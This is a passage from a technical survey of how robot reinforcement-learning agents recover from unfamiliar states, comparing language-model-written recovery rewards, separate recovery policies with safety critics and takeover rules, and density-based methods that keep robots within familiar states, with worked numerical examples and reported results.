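Running the code also can't reveal that the language model misunderstood the goal. In one Text2Reward experiment, the instruction was for Ant to lie down, but the robot ended up the wrong way up. A person watching a video pointed this out, and GPT-4 rewrote the reward. LaMOuR has no such feedback step, so a similar mistake in a recovery reward, such as rewarding the height of Ant's torso but not its orientation, could go unnoticed until after a full retraining run.

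In a related setting, *Stage-Transition Dense Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model to divide expert videos of a task into stages, then trains networks to recognise the current stage and the progress within it. With K stages, the reward is k/K for having reached stage k (counting from 0), plus up to 1/K for progress within that stage. A robot halfway through the third of four stages earns 2/4 + 0.5/4 = 0.625.

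For tasks that involve gripping, a separate network must confirm a stable grasp before the stage advances. When Yang and colleagues removed this network on two tasks, the reward moved to the next stage before the robot had a firm hold, an error they call "stage leakage". The robot often carried on to the target with an empty gripper or dropped the object on the way. With four stages, one premature advance raises the reward by 0.25 per step, as much as completing a stage.

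Their reward also does the opposite of a recovery reward in unfamiliar states. When the camera images look too different from the training data, the system resets the stage to the first and the progress to zero. This stops an agent from earning reward by confusing the networks, but it doesn't indicate which way a robot in an unfamiliar state should go.

### When the check is wrong

A mistake in LaMOuR's check misdirects both the reward and policy consolidation. For example, the humanoid's original training ended whenever its torso fell below 1 metre. If GPT-4o had written a check that passes any height above 0.7 metres, the reward for running would replace the recovery reward as soon as the robot knelt with its torso at 0.8 metres. The consolidation penalty would also pull the robot towards its original policy, which was never trained in that position. The robot would probably end up shuffling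 along the floor.

A check that is too strict causes a different failure. Suppose it passes only torso heights above 1.5 metres, but the humanoid runs with its torso at 1.3 metres (an invented figure). Even after it had fully recovered, the humanoid would keep getting the recovery reward, which would probably be highest when it stood as tall as it could. It would earn nothing for running, and no penalty would protect its ability to run, so it would learn to stand still and could forget the original task.

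Small errors in the score affect consolidation less when the score is graded. If SeRO's uncertainty distance is 0.4 instead of the correct 0.3, the weight on the penalty is 0.6 instead of 0.7. LaMOuR's weight can only be 0 or 1, so a small error near the threshold can switch it from one to the other.

A state can meet even a sensible height limit and still be one that the original policy can't handle. In the relay experiments by Lan and colleagues, SAC agents that took over an upright, moving humanoid from another agent failed 38% of the time. The harm is smaller here, because the robot is on its feet and the task reward can teach it to keep its balance. But the penalty would pull it back towards actions that make it fall.

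An engineer could test the check before retraining by confirming that it returns 1 for nearly all the states stored from the training phase and 0 for the accident. If a simulator is available, a better test would be to start the original policy from a range of states that pass the check and count how often it completes the task. LaMOuR's procedure includes neither test. Its PushChair check was evidently good enough, because the success rate there depends on where the chair ends up, not on the check's output.

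### What people still supply

LaMOuR automates the design of the reward, but a person or another system still has to notice that the robot is in an unfamiliar state and start the procedure. Kim and colleagues suggest adding an anomaly detector in future work. The method also needs a picture taken from outside the robot, which a simulator can easily provide but a robot alone in a corridor may not have.

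People write the description of the environment, and on PushChair they also gave the reward code extra measurements, such as the distance from the arms to the nearest part of the chair. An engineer might well have provided that distance anyway, because it is also useful for ordinary pushing. But the code can base rewards only on the information people give it, and an unexpected accident may depend on something nobody thought to measure.

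The scaling coefficient λ is another manual choice, and a suitable value depends on the range of the reward that the language model writes. If GPT-4o had written a reward that runs from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 1, λ would have to be 100 times smaller to have the same effect. A person who reran the procedure for a new accident might have to adjust λ again.

LaMOuR's experiments all ran in simulation, where the tilt of a chair or the height of a torso is known exactly. A real robot would have to estimate these values from its sensors at every step of retraining, and it would also have to get through retraining without breaking.

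### Choosing from a fixed library of terms

ReCoVLA corrects large pretrained policies known as vision-language-action (VLA) policies. It does all of its recovery training in simulation, so it does not need exact measurements on the real robot. It also gives the language model much less freedom. Hu and colleagues consider rewards and thresholds too unstable when a model writes them freely, so their model fills in a form, and software with fixed rules builds the reward from it.

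The original policy first attempts its task in simulation. A vision-language model, Qwen3-VL, processes the failed attempts and outputs the type of failure, the stage where recovery has to start, the objects involved, its confidence, and which reward terms to use from a small library. The library has four kinds of terms, which reward moving one thing closer to another, grasping, placing and closing.

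Suppose the robot has put a piece of broccoli in the yellow bowl instead of the red dish. The form lists the gripper, the broccoli, the bowl and the dish. The software, which Hu and colleagues call a compiler, proceeds as follows.

1. It checks that the failure is a known type and that the model's confidence is high enough.
2. It matches each name on the form to an object in the simulator and gives it a role, so the broccoli becomes the object to move and the red dish becomes the target.
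3. It fills in each selected term with the objects that the term needs. The grasping term gets the gripper and the broccoli, and the placing term gets the broccoli and the dish.
4. It adds the gates for this type of failure, such as grasping before placing.

If a name doesn't match any object, or a term lacks an object that it needs, the compiler rejects the form and produces no reward. This catches some errors that would go unnoticed in free-form code, but it can't detect when the model has left out a useful term. For example, a form with a placing term but no grasping term could pass every check, and the gate would then keep the placing term off until the robot grasped the broccoli by chance.

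The library also limits which accidents the method can handle. None of its four kinds of term measures whether an object is upright, so it couldn't express LaMOuR's reward for the fallen chair without a new kind of term.

For each type of failure, a small correction policy trains for 300,000 steps in simulation, starting from a scene that reproduces the failure. The reward uses exact positions from the simulator, but the policy receives only the VLA's internal features, which are also available on the real robot. The policies then run on a physical robot without further training.

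During operation, the vision-language model examines five images taken 15 seconds apart and decides whether to switch on a correction. The images span a minute, which is fast enough to correct a misplaced vegetable but too slow to help a robot that is losing its balance. On the physical robot, the model identified the type of failure correctly in 99 of 117 cases, though it was told which task the robot was doing. All 117 cases were real failures, so this figure doesn't measure how often the model would raise a false alarm.

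### Familiar and substituted objects

Hu and colleagues tested the physical robot on three tasks, first with the usual objects and then with substitutes that differed in appearance or shape. The table compares the original VLA policy, π0.5, with and without ReCoVLA's corrections. Each success rate comes from 20 trials.

| Task | Usual objects: original policy | Usual objects: with recovery | Substitute | Substitute: original policy | Substitute: with recovery |
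|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting vegetables | 25% | 60% | Tomato for pumpkin | 0% | 50% |
| Throwing away cans | 45% | 75% | Taller can | 30% | 70% |
| Packing a toolbox | 10% | 50% | Tape for cable | 0% | 40% |
| Average | 26.7% | 61.7% | | 10.0% | 53.3% |

With the substitutes, success rose from 6 of 60 trials to 32 of 60, a difference far too large to be chance. The only baseline in this test is the original policy with no recovery training, so the result shows that having these corrections helps with unfamiliar objects, but not that the compiled reward is better than a simpler one.

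The trials with the usual objects included simpler rewards. Corrections trained with all the terms relevant to the failure but no gates succeeded in 40.0% of trials, compared with 61.7% for the full method. (Hu and colleagues report a lead of 18.3 points on the physical robot in their text, but their results for each task give 21.7.) Corrections trained with every term relevant to the task averaged 26.7%, the same as no recovery. On the vegetables, they did worse than no recovery, with 2 successes in 20 trials against 5. Those numbers are too small to prove harm, but these corrections also did worse in simulation, with 4 successes against 6. Rewarding everything relevant to the task appears to work much less well than identifying what went wrong and rewarding its correction.

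ReCoVLA also raised the average of a second VLA policy, OpenVLA, from 15% to 35% on the physical robot. In simulation with π0.5, ReCoVLA succeeded in 40 of 60 trials, compared with 26 for RACER, an earlier method that uses language to guide recovery.

The substitutions are unfamiliar in a different way from a fall. A tomato looks different from a pumpkin, but the robot drops it or puts it in the wrong dish in much the same way, and the correction policies had practised for those failures. Hu and colleagues state that every failure must be reproducible in simulation before deployment, and that the system can't learn a new correction during a physical trial. LaMOuR, by contrast, can write a reward after an accident that nobody prepared for, but its robot then has to learn from that reward.

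### Recovery without a new reward

A robot may not need to learn anything to recover from some failures. In *RoboDuo*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that a failed attempt at a long task often leaves it partly finished, and that the missing steps are short skills that appear in many demonstrations. In their system, a coding agent (a language model that writes and runs programs) checks whether the robot has completed the instruction. If it hasn't, the agent uses a second VLA policy, trained on these short skills, to carry out the remaining steps.

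Wang and colleagues report improvements with two different VLA policies on simulated tasks, with the largest gains on long tasks. They also report successful recoveries on a real robot. The language model must still judge correctly whether the task is complete, but it no longer has to design a reward, and the robot can try again immediately without retraining. This works only if the robot already has the skill it needs. For example, an arm that has put hundreds of objects into bowls can pick up a dropped one and repeat the step, but an Ant that has only walked hasn't learned to turn over.

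## Handing control to a separate recovery policy

Like RoboDuo, researchers in safe reinforcement learning, which aims to limit accidents during training, divide the work between two policies. They train a task policy and a recovery policy, which takes over in risky or unfamiliar states and later gives control back. The two policies have separate weights, so learning to recover can't make the robot forget its task.

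A takeover rule decides which policy acts at each step. Most rules use a safety critic, a learned function that estimates how likely an action is to lead to a safety violation, such as hitting a wall. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), recovery policies are especially useful when it is easier to recognise the boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour than to learn the best policy. For example, a robot may learn that a cliff edge is dangerous long before it learns to run well.

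### Stopping before the point of no return

*Leave No Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) aims to let robots practise without a person putting everything back after each attempt. It jointly trains a forward policy, which attempts the task, and a reset policy, which returns the robot to a starting state. The reset policy gets a high reward in states that are common at the start of an episode, such as standing upright for a walking robot. MEDAL's backward policy does a similar job, but *Leave No Trace* also uses the reset policy's critic to block dangerous actions.

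1. The forward policy proposes an action a in the current state s.
2. The reset policy's critic estimates Q_reset(s, a), the return that the reset policy can expect if the robot takes this action and then tries to go back.
3. If the estimate is below a threshold, Q_min, the robot doesn't take the action and the reset policy takes over. Eysenbach and colleagues call this an early abort. Otherwise, the robot takes the action and the forward policy learns from the result.
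4. After an abort, or at the end of the attempt, the reset policy runs for a fixed number of steps and learns from them.
5. If the robot still hasn't reached a starting state after N tries, a person resets it.

If the reset policy receives a reward of 1 for returning and 0 otherwise, Q_reset is the probability of returning. A threshold of 0.4 then blocks every action that leaves less than a 40% chance of returning. In a small grid world, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut manual resets by 78% without increasing the number of steps the agent needed to solve the task.

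Eysenbach and colleagues also tested the method on simulated robots, with five random seeds each. In one task, an arm pushes a puck to a target and can knock it out of reach. The arm learned somewhat more slowly than with ordinary training but reached the same reward with half the manual resets. In another task, a two-dimensional runner can jump off a cliff. The runner needed about a tenth as many manual resets as with ordinary training and ended with a substantially higher reward, probably because it spent less of its training at the bottom of the cliff.

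A critic's estimates are unreliable in unfamiliar states, so Eysenbach and colleagues train 20 critics and abort if any estimate is below the threshold. With a single critic, the arm failed to learn the puck task and still needed many manual resets. But on the simulated robots, the choice between the lowest, average and highest of the 20 estimates made little difference. The researchers suggest that an ensemble helps mainly by making the estimates less biased in unfamiliar states.

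Adding more critics won't remove one limit of the method. As Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge, the agent can't learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has been in that state, or a similar one, and needed a manual reset. The runner, for example, has to go over the cliff before it can learn to stay away from the edge. That is acceptable in a simulator, but not when the accident would destroy a real robot.

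### Learning from examples of violations

One way around this is to show the agent some accidents beforehand. In *Recovery RL*, Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) start with a set of recorded steps that includes constraint violations. For their navigation tasks, they placed the robot at random positions and drove it into the nearest obstacle. The examples don't need to show the task being done.

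The safety critic learns from these examples to satisfy the equation

Q_risk(s, a) = c + (1 − c) · γ_risk · E[Q_risk(s′, a′)],

where c is 1 if state s violates a constraint and 0 otherwise, and γ_risk is a discount factor for risk. The equation has the same form as the one for an ordinary critic, with violations in place of rewards. The factor (1 − c) stops the sum at the first violation, which also ends the episode.

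If the robot is certain to hit a wall in k steps, Q_risk is γ_risk to the power k. In one navigation task, Thananjeyan and colleagues set γ_risk to 0.8 and the threshold for takeover to 0.3. The recovery policy takes over when a certain collision is five steps away (0.8⁵ = 0.33), but not six (0.8⁶ = 0.26). A 50% chance of a collision in two steps also triggers a takeover (0.5 × 0.8² = 0.32). In a maze, they set γ_risk to 0.5 and the threshold to 0.15, so a certain collision triggers a takeover only when it is at most two steps away.

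The recovery policy learns to choose actions with the lowest Q_risk. In effect, it gets a recovery reward for reducing risk, but it is a separate network from the task policy. The recovery policy and the safety critic first train on the recorded examples, then keep learning while the task policy practises. At each step, the task policy proposes an action. If that action's Q_risk is above the threshold, the robot takes the recovery policy's action instead. Control can return to the task policy on the next step.

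After a takeover, the task policy's replay pool stores the action it proposed, together with the result of the action the robot took. The task policy therefore learns that when it proposes driving into a wall, the robot backs away from the wall. When Thananjeyan and colleagues stored the executed action instead, the robot rarely completed its task, because nothing taught the task policy to stop proposing unsafe actions. The safety critic, by contrast, learns from the executed action, because it has to predict what that action leads to.

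Recovery RL was tested on six simulated tasks, with ten seeds each, and on a real surgical robot that had to move around obstacles using camera images. The score is the number of successes divided by the number of violations, with 1 added to each to avoid dividing by zero. Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times higher than the next best method in simulation and about 3 times higher on the real robot, where each method had three runs. The ratio magnifies small differences when violations are rare. With 100 successes, for example, a single violation halves the score from 101 to 50.5.

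Performance depends heavily on the recorded examples. In a task where the robot has to lift one block without toppling its neighbours, the critic and the recovery policy first trained on 20,000 recorded steps, 363 of them violations. Performance was still good with 1,000 steps, but it fell sharply with fewer and was much worse without this initial training.

Thananjeyan and colleagues also checked which policy was in control when violations happened. On the block task, it was the recovery policy in at least 95% of cases. The critic had detected the danger, but either it did so too late or the recovery policy couldn't deal with it. A better recovery policy would help here. On the real robot, the recovery policy was never in control when a violation happened. The critic had failed to detect the danger, which a better recovery policy wouldn't fix.

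### Deadlock at the edge of the risky zone

Two policies with different aims can also interfere with each other. *Learning to Recover for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yuan and Ren, 2023, a different group from the one behind RoboDuo) describes a robot that has to reach a target with an obstacle directly in front of it. The task policy drives the robot straight at the target. When the robot enters the risky zone around the obstacle, the recovery policy backs it out, then the task policy drives it in again. The robot can keep moving back and forth at the edge of the zone even after training has converged.

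The robot would earn more reward by going around the obstacle, but it still ends up backing out if it only slightly changes its angle of approach. This looks like another local optimum, similar to the overturned Ant that learns to scrabble along on its back.

To prevent the deadlock, Wang and colleagues add a reward for agreeing with the recovery policy:

b(s, a) = α · f(Q_risk(s, a)) · ⟨a, a_rec⟩.

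Here a is the task policy's proposed action, a_rec is the recovery policy's action, and α sets the size of the reward. The function f rises from 0 to 1 as the risk increases, so the extra reward has little effect in safe areas. The last factor is the dot product of the two actions. If both have length 1, it is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

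Suppose α is 1 and the recovery action points directly away from an obstacle. Driving at the obstacle is risky, so f might be 0.9 (an invented value, like the next one) and the extra reward −0.9. Backing away is less risky, so f might be 0.2 and the extra reward 0.2. A robot that drove in and backed out would lose 0.7 in total, so it couldn't gain reward by going back and forth the way the bicycle in Klassen's example does. A sideways move, which might lead around the obstacle, gets an extra reward of 0.

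This reward, unlike the switched reward in SeRO, is added to the task reward, which stays on everywhere. It also requires a trained recovery policy, because it rewards the agent for agreeing with that policy. Wang and colleagues obtain one in two stages before task training begins. First, a robot moves at random and the safety critic learns from its collisions. Then the recovery policy trains in the same environment, with −Q_risk as its reward.

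To find out what the task policy itself had learned, they switched off takeover after training and ran each policy ten times. In the table, the cost is the number of steps in unsafe states. The last two rows use different formulas for f, one based on a sigmoid and the other on a bell curve.

| How the task policy trained | Task reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| No safety measures | 22.1 | 15.84 |
| With takeover | 23.7 | 8.0 |
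| With takeover and agreement reward (sigmoid) | 22.2 | 4.32 |
| With takeover and agreement reward (bell curve) | 22.6 | 5.8 |

Training with takeover halved the cost. The agreement reward cut it by a further 28% to 46% but lowered task reward by about 5%. Wang and colleagues don't give the spread between runs, so the difference between the two formulas could easily be noise. The table is decent evidence that the agreement reward makes the task policy safer, but it doesn't show that the reward prevents the deadlock, because they don't report how often robots got stuck.

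The agreement reward made much less difference during training, when the recovery policy could take over. It raised the ratio of average reward to average cost only from 2.56 to about 2.67. The ratio for a robot with no safety measures was 1.32. The agreement reward mainly helps the robot cope later without the recovery policy.

The agreement reward can't replace takeover during training. When Wang and colleagues used the reward alone, the robot gradually became safer than one with no safety measures, but staying safe throughout training still required takeover. This is expected, because a robot learns from the reward only by entering the risky zone, and at first it hasn't learned how to act there.

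### What the safety critic should predict

The three safety critics described so far predict different things. The critic in Leave No Trace predicts whether the reset policy can get the robot back. The critic in Recovery RL predicts whether the current combination of two policies will cause a violation. Wang and colleagues' critic predicts whether a robot that moves at random will have an accident.

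In tests, a critic that predicted outcomes for a robot moving at random led to more reward and less cost than the true distance to the nearest obstacle, which in turn did better than a critic for the recovery policy. The random-movement critic's estimates fell off evenly in every direction from an obstacle, while those for the recovery policy were patchy. A robot moving at random collides everywhere, which may have given the critic more to learn from.

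In *SAC-Loco*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) take the opposite approach with a four-legged robot that has to withstand strong pushes. (The name doesn't refer to soft actor-critic.) They run the robot's normal walking policy in simulation until the robot falls, and save the states from the 150 steps before each fall. They then restart the simulator from each saved state with the recovery policy in control, and label the state by whether the robot recovers. The safety critic learns to predict these labels from the robot's sensors. When the critic's estimate drops below a threshold, the recovery policy takes over.

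This directly measures whether a takeover would work, and the recovery policy also practises from the saved states. But a low threshold can delay the takeover too long. With a threshold of 0.5, the recovery policy would take over only when it was already as likely to fail as to succeed. A higher threshold would interrupt the walking policy more often.

All these critics learn from accidents that have already happened, in simulation or reality, so they may underestimate the risk in unfamiliar states. *SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) therefore adds a second trigger to the takeover rule. Its safety critic estimates both the risk of an action and the critic's own epistemic uncertainty in a single pass through the network. The recovery policy takes over if either is too high.

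Shithil and Liu tested SEVI on a real robot arm that learned to plug in a USB connector, with three three-hour training sessions for each method. They counted excessive force and contact with protected parts of a motherboard as unsafe events. SEVI had 15 unsafe events on average, compared with 35 for an ordinary safety critic that triggered takeover on risk alone. SEVI's final policy succeeded in 83% of attempts, compared with 68% for the other method. Both methods used the same recovery policy, so the difference comes from the critic and the takeover rule. When Shithil and Liu switched off the uncertainty trigger but kept their own critic, there were 32 unsafe events, so most of the reduction evidently came from the uncertainty trigger.

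Using uncertainty and risk together to trigger recovery led to 31% fewer unsafe events than using uncertainty alone, and 24% fewer than using risk alone, across the USB task and two simulated ones. This makes sense because a robot can be about to drop something in a familiar state, or be safe in an unfamiliar one.

Even with both triggers, the critic missed many accidents in unfamiliar conditions. It identified 82% of unsafe runs in the usual set-up but only 57% when the researchers added distracting objects and rearranged the cables. An ordinary safety critic identified 51% and raised far more false alarms. Early in training, Shithil and Liu also saw repeated switching close to failure, much like the deadlock Wang and colleagues describe. In the run they plot, takeovers became rarer as the task policy improved.

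A takeover helps only if the recovery policy can handle the state in which it takes over. SEVI's recovery policy learned from 200 recoveries that a person performed by remote control on the USB task, all starting near known kinds of failure. If uncertainty triggers the takeover, the state may be just as unfamiliar to the recovery policy. The recovery policy's reward is −Q_risk, which has no term for uncertainty, so it doesn't directly guide the robot back to familiar states the way SeRO's recovery reward does.

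### Learning from two controllers at once

Recovery RL trains its task policy with SAC, which can learn from actions that another controller chose. PPO can't do this reliably, because it assumes that the policy being trained chose every action in the data. *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) explains how takeover distorts PPO's updates and how to correct them.

PPO makes an action more likely if good returns followed it. The basic update for one action is the gradient of log π(a|s), multiplied by the return. If the policy draws an action from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the gradient of log π(a|s) with respect to μ is (a − μ)/σ². This gradient averages to zero over actions the policy drew itself, because they are distributed symmetrically around the mean. So the mean moves only if the actions on one side lead to better returns.

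Suppose that μ is 0, σ is 0.5 and the recovery policy always chooses 1. The gradient is then 1/0.25 = 4 every time. If returns are positive, this bias pulls the mean towards 1 at every takeover, whether or not the recovery helped. A standard correction, importance sampling, reweights each action by the ratio of its probabilities under the two policies. But a recovery policy that always makes the same choice in a given state has no probability density to divide by.

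Daneshmand and colleagues prove that leaving the recovery steps out of the sum removes the bias:

∇J = E[ Σₜ 1(sₜ is in the safe region) · ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ) · R ].

J is the expected return of the two controllers together, and R is the return of the whole run. The indicator 1(·) is 1 inside the safe region, where the main policy acts, and 0 outside it. The recovery policy is frozen, so its choice of action in a given state doesn't depend on the main policy's weights, and its steps contribute nothing to the true gradient. R still includes the rewards from recovery. If an action takes the robot out of the safe region and the recovery fails, the low return discourages that action.

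The claim that Recovery RL's relabelling also causes bias when used with PPO seems doubtful if the recovery policy always takes over outside the safe region. There, it acts whatever the main policy proposes, so the proposal has no effect on the return. The proposal's gradient then averages to zero, which adds noise to the update but no bias.

The safe region limits how far the robot's height and tilt may be from normal standing. It starts small and grows during training. SafeExplorer calculates the value of each recovery from what happened, not from the critic's estimate. It also trains the main policy to imitate the recovery policy's actions, but only those from successful recoveries.

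The table shows the average number of falls during training over ten seeds. Go1 is a simulated version of a commercial four-legged robot. The last two columns include the falls that occurred while the recovery policy was learning.

| Robot | PPO | SafeExplorer | Reduction | Falls while training the recovery policy | Reduction with these included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3,899 | 15.3 | 255-fold | 168 | 21-fold |
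| Ant | 37,600 | 866 | 43-fold | 17,723 | 2.0-fold |
| Go1 | 17,458 | 830 | 21-fold | 5,469 | 2.8-fold |

The reductions in the fourth column don't count falls that happen while the recovery controller is being trained. That training took 5 million steps for HalfCheetah, 3 million for Ant and 10 million for Go1. The falls do almost no harm if it takes place in a simulator, and one controller can serve many training runs. But all of SafeExplorer's experiments are in simulation too, so the reduction on a real robot is unknown.

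PPO is also easy to beat on falls because it takes no precautions against them. Daneshmand and colleagues also tested CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, which penalise falls but have no recovery policy. On HalfCheetah, these had 17 and 9 falls, about as few as SafeExplorer. On Ant, CPO had 838 falls, slightly fewer than SafeExplorer, and it needed no earlier falls to train a recovery policy. SafeExplorer earned much more reward in both environments (2,698 compared with 1,153 for CPO on Ant). It had far fewer falls than both methods only on Go1, with 830 compared with 12,859 for the better of the two.

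Masking alone doesn't explain these results. With masking but neither of the other components, HalfCheetah's reward was 1,982, the lowest of the variants tested. An unmasked version earned at least as much reward as SafeExplorer on HalfCheetah and Go1, but had 11 and 3.4 times as many falls, respectively. On Ant, imitating successful recoveries made the biggest difference, adding 2,524 to the reward.

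Ant's recovery policy was the weakest of the three, and 8.7% of its interventions ended in a fall, compared with 0.2% on HalfCheetah and at most 3% on Go1. Imitating only the successes seems to have kept the main policy in states where the recovery policy could still help. In replays of the recovery policy from the states where it had taken over, the robot survived 91% of the time with SafeExplorer and 70% without the imitation. These figures come from one training run each.

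On Ant, the main policy also learned to manage mostly without the recovery policy. With takeover switched off after training, it earned a reward of 3,124 and fell 90 times in the evaluation, while PPO's policy earned 299 and fell 939 times. On Go1, the recovery policy still acted on about 5% of steps at the end of training, and Daneshmand and colleagues recommend leaving it on permanently.

A bad enough recovery policy does more harm than good. On Walker2D, some weak controllers led to about three times as many falls as PPO and prevented the robot from learning its task. Daneshmand and colleagues recommend testing a controller before using it, by starting it in states from which the robot would otherwise fall and counting how often it prevents the fall.

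### Recovery policies compared with recovery rewards

A separate recovery policy requires someone to decide in advance what counts as a problem. Recovery RL needs a definition of a violation and recorded examples, SEVI also needs human demonstrations, and SafeExplorer needs a hand-designed measure of distance from normal standing. The recovery rewards in SeRO and LaMOuR need none of these, so they are more attractive when nobody knows what will go wrong.

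A recovery policy can act immediately because it has done most or all of its learning before the robot is deployed. A stumbling robot can therefore recover within a second. With a recovery reward, the robot has to retrain first. SeRO's 1 million steps would take Ant almost 14 hours of continuous movement, and a real robot would spend that time thrashing about on the floor.

Recovery RL and SafeExplorer cover the moments before an accident and end the episode at a violation or a fall. Neither was designed for a robot that is already on its back, whereas SeRO covers the time after the accident. SafeExplorer trained its recovery policy for Ant from many random postures but deliberately kept the robot face up, so it never started from the overturned position in SeRO's experiments.

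In an unfamiliar state, the takeover rule can fail to detect the problem, or the recovery policy can fail to solve it. SafeExplorer's rule detects abnormal postures well, because any large tilt triggers it, whether or not the robot has been in that position before. It would miss a problem that doesn't change the robot's height or tilt, such as a slippery floor, until the robot began to topple. SEVI's uncertainty trigger could in principle detect more kinds of problems, though it missed 43% of unsafe runs in changed conditions. In both methods, the recovery policy is reliable only in states like those it trained on. Some skills will carry over to new states, but the policy can't learn a missing skill during a recovery.

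Returning control to the task policy can also fail. Recovery RL and SEVI guide the robot towards low-risk states, but the task policy may not be able to handle them. In the relay experiments by Lan and colleagues, many handovers failed even though the robot was upright. In Recovery RL, SEVI and SafeExplorer, the task policy trains alongside the recovery policy, so its training includes the states where it regains control. A finished walking policy wouldn't have had that training, so an engineer adding a recovery policy to it would do better to reward the recovery policy for reaching states that are familiar to the walking policy.

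A robot could have both a recovery policy for foreseeable stumbles and a recovery reward for when that policy fails. The robot would use the reward to retrain the recovery policy and keep the walking policy frozen. The walking policy wouldn't need a penalty against forgetting, although the recovery policy might forget some of its older recoveries. SeRO and LaMOuR both retrain the task policy, so their results don't show how well this would work.

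## Keeping the agent within familiar states

Preventive methods rule out actions that would lead a robot away from familiar states. They act earlier than a recovery policy, which takes over when the robot is already close to trouble.

### Avoiding uncertain plans

Kahn and colleagues (2017) helped robots avoid collisions by steering them away from plans whose results a learned model was unsure about. As Kim and colleagues describe it, the planner estimates the model's uncertainty about each of a fixed set of short action sequences and considers it along with the sequence's cost. If one sequence has a cost of 10 and an uncertainty of 3, and another has a cost of 12 and an uncertainty of 0.5 (invented values), a planner that adds the two numbers picks the second, because its total is 12.5 instead of 13.

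Henaff and colleagues (2019) apply the penalty during training instead. They train the policy on trajectories simulated by the learned model and penalise it for trajectories where the model's predictions are very uncertain.

Neither method accounts for what happens after the simulated trajectory ends. A ten-step plan can stay within familiar states and still leave the robot where every possible next step leads to an unfamiliar state.

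### Looking further ahead

Kang, Gradu and colleagues (2022), in *Lyapunov Density Models*, solve this problem with a function that covers the whole future. They first train a density model on recorded data to estimate P(s, a), which is how common each pair of state and action is. They then define

E(s, a) = −log P(s, a),

which is low for familiar pairs and high for rare ones. A simple safeguard would allow only actions with a low E, but E contains no information about what happens next.

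The Lyapunov density model, G, adds that information. It gets its name from Lyapunov functions, which engineers use to prove that a system can stay near a stable point. Kang and colleagues start with G equal to E and repeatedly apply this backup equation:

G(s, a) ← max{E(s, a), γ · min over a′ of G(s′, a′)}.

Here s′ is the state that follows action a, and a′ is the next action. The equation resembles the update for an ordinary critic, except that G keeps only the highest value of E along the way instead of adding up rewards. With γ = 1, G(s, a) is the highest E that the robot will encounter if it takes action a and then follows the most familiar route available. The lowest density on that route is therefore e^(−G).

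Suppose a robot can be walking, tipping over or lying on the floor. While walking, it can take a normal step or lunge. A lunge makes it tip over, and then it can only fall. The recordings contain many lunges but almost no time on the floor, because they usually stop when the robot falls. The probabilities in the table are invented.

| State and action | Next state | P | E | G after one update | G after two updates |
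|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking, step | Walking | 0.300 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Walking, lunge | Tipping | 0.400 | 0.92 | 1.21 | 6.91 |
| Tipping, fall | Floor | 0.299 | 1.21 | 6.91 | 6.91 |
| Floor, lie still | Floor | 0.001 | 6.91 | 6.91 | 6.91 |

Each update carries the floor's high value one step further back, and the values stop changing after the second update. If the lowest acceptable density c is 0.1, the limit on both E and G is −log 0.1 = 2.30. A limit on E allows the lunge, which is even more familiar than a normal step, while a limit on G allows only the step.

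To control a robot, Kang and colleagues combine G with a learned model of the robot's dynamics. The planner looks for the sequence of actions with the highest predicted reward that keeps G at or below −log c, carries out the first action, and plans again. In their experiments, it planned only one step ahead. For a version of Hopper that has to reach a target position, it drew 1,024 random actions, discarded those that exceeded the limit on G, and chose the remaining action with the highest predicted reward. If no action met the limit, a policy trained to minimise G chose the action instead.

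Planning further ahead with a limit on E wouldn't fix the problem in general. For any planning horizon, Kang and colleagues construct a case where that limit leads the agent into a very low-density state, even with perfect knowledge of the dynamics and the data.

### What the guarantee covers

If G is correct and the robot's first action is within the limit, the robot can stay at a density of at least c forever. This follows from the backup equation with γ = 1. G(s, a) is at least as high as the lowest G in the next state, so after an action within the limit, the next state also has at least one such action, and so does every state after that if the robot keeps choosing them. G is also never lower than E, so every action within the limit has a density of at least c.

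The guarantee assumes that the system is deterministic, meaning that the state and action alone determine the next state. A push from a passer-by breaks that assumption. The guarantee also requires an accurate density model, an accurate G and a planner that finds an allowed action whenever one exists.

Kang and colleagues prove a weaker bound for a learned, imperfect G. If γ is below 1, this bound loosens over time even when the learning is perfect. At γ = 0.99 and c = 0.1, the guaranteed density after 100 steps is only about 0.002. They used γ = 1 in two of their three tasks, but the bound for that case assumes G and the density model nearly agree after some number of steps.

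Familiarity doesn't guarantee safety. If the recordings contained hundreds of crashes, crashing would count as familiar. *Lyapunov-Guided Self-Alignment* (2026) suggests that familiarity and safety often go together in practice. It applies a density-based Lyapunov function to agents already trained on recorded data. The agents became safer in most of the test environments, including agents trained without any information about safety costs. The common states in the data were mostly low-cost, which probably explains the result.

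Kang and colleagues tested their method on Hopper, a lunar lander and a simulated patient whose blood glucose had to stay near a target. With five random seeds per task, planning with a limit on G earned a higher median reward on all three than planning with a limit on E, a limit on disagreement within an ensemble, or no limit. Each method used its best threshold, and the threshold mattered a lot. Hopper fell over with a loose limit on G, reached its target with a moderate one, and stood still with a very strict one.

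G may also have had an advantage in this comparison. For Hopper and the lunar lander, Kang and colleagues manually assigned a very low density to the points where recordings ended in failure. They describe this as part of training G, so the limit on E may not have benefited from it.

### Filtering the controller's actions

Castañeda, Nishimura and colleagues (2023), in *In-Distribution Barrier Functions*, leave the robot's controller unchanged and correct its actions only when necessary. They learn a function B that is positive in familiar states and negative elsewhere. At each step, their filter finds the action closest to the controller's proposal that satisfies

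dB/dt + κ(B) ≥ 0.

Here dB/dt is the rate at which B would change, and κ is an increasing function that is zero when B is zero. If κ(B) = B, for example, B may fall by up to 0.5 per second when it is 0.5, by up to 0.1 per second when it is 0.1, and not at all when it is zero. The filter therefore does not restrict the robot in the middle of the familiar region, but restricts it more and more towards the edge.

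Castañeda and colleagues train B on recordings of safe behaviour and create their own examples of unfamiliar states, so they don't need to crash a robot to collect examples.

1. A network learns which actions are likely in each recorded state.
2. The method draws random actions and keeps those that the network rates as unlikely.
3. A learned dynamics model predicts where each of these actions would lead after one step.
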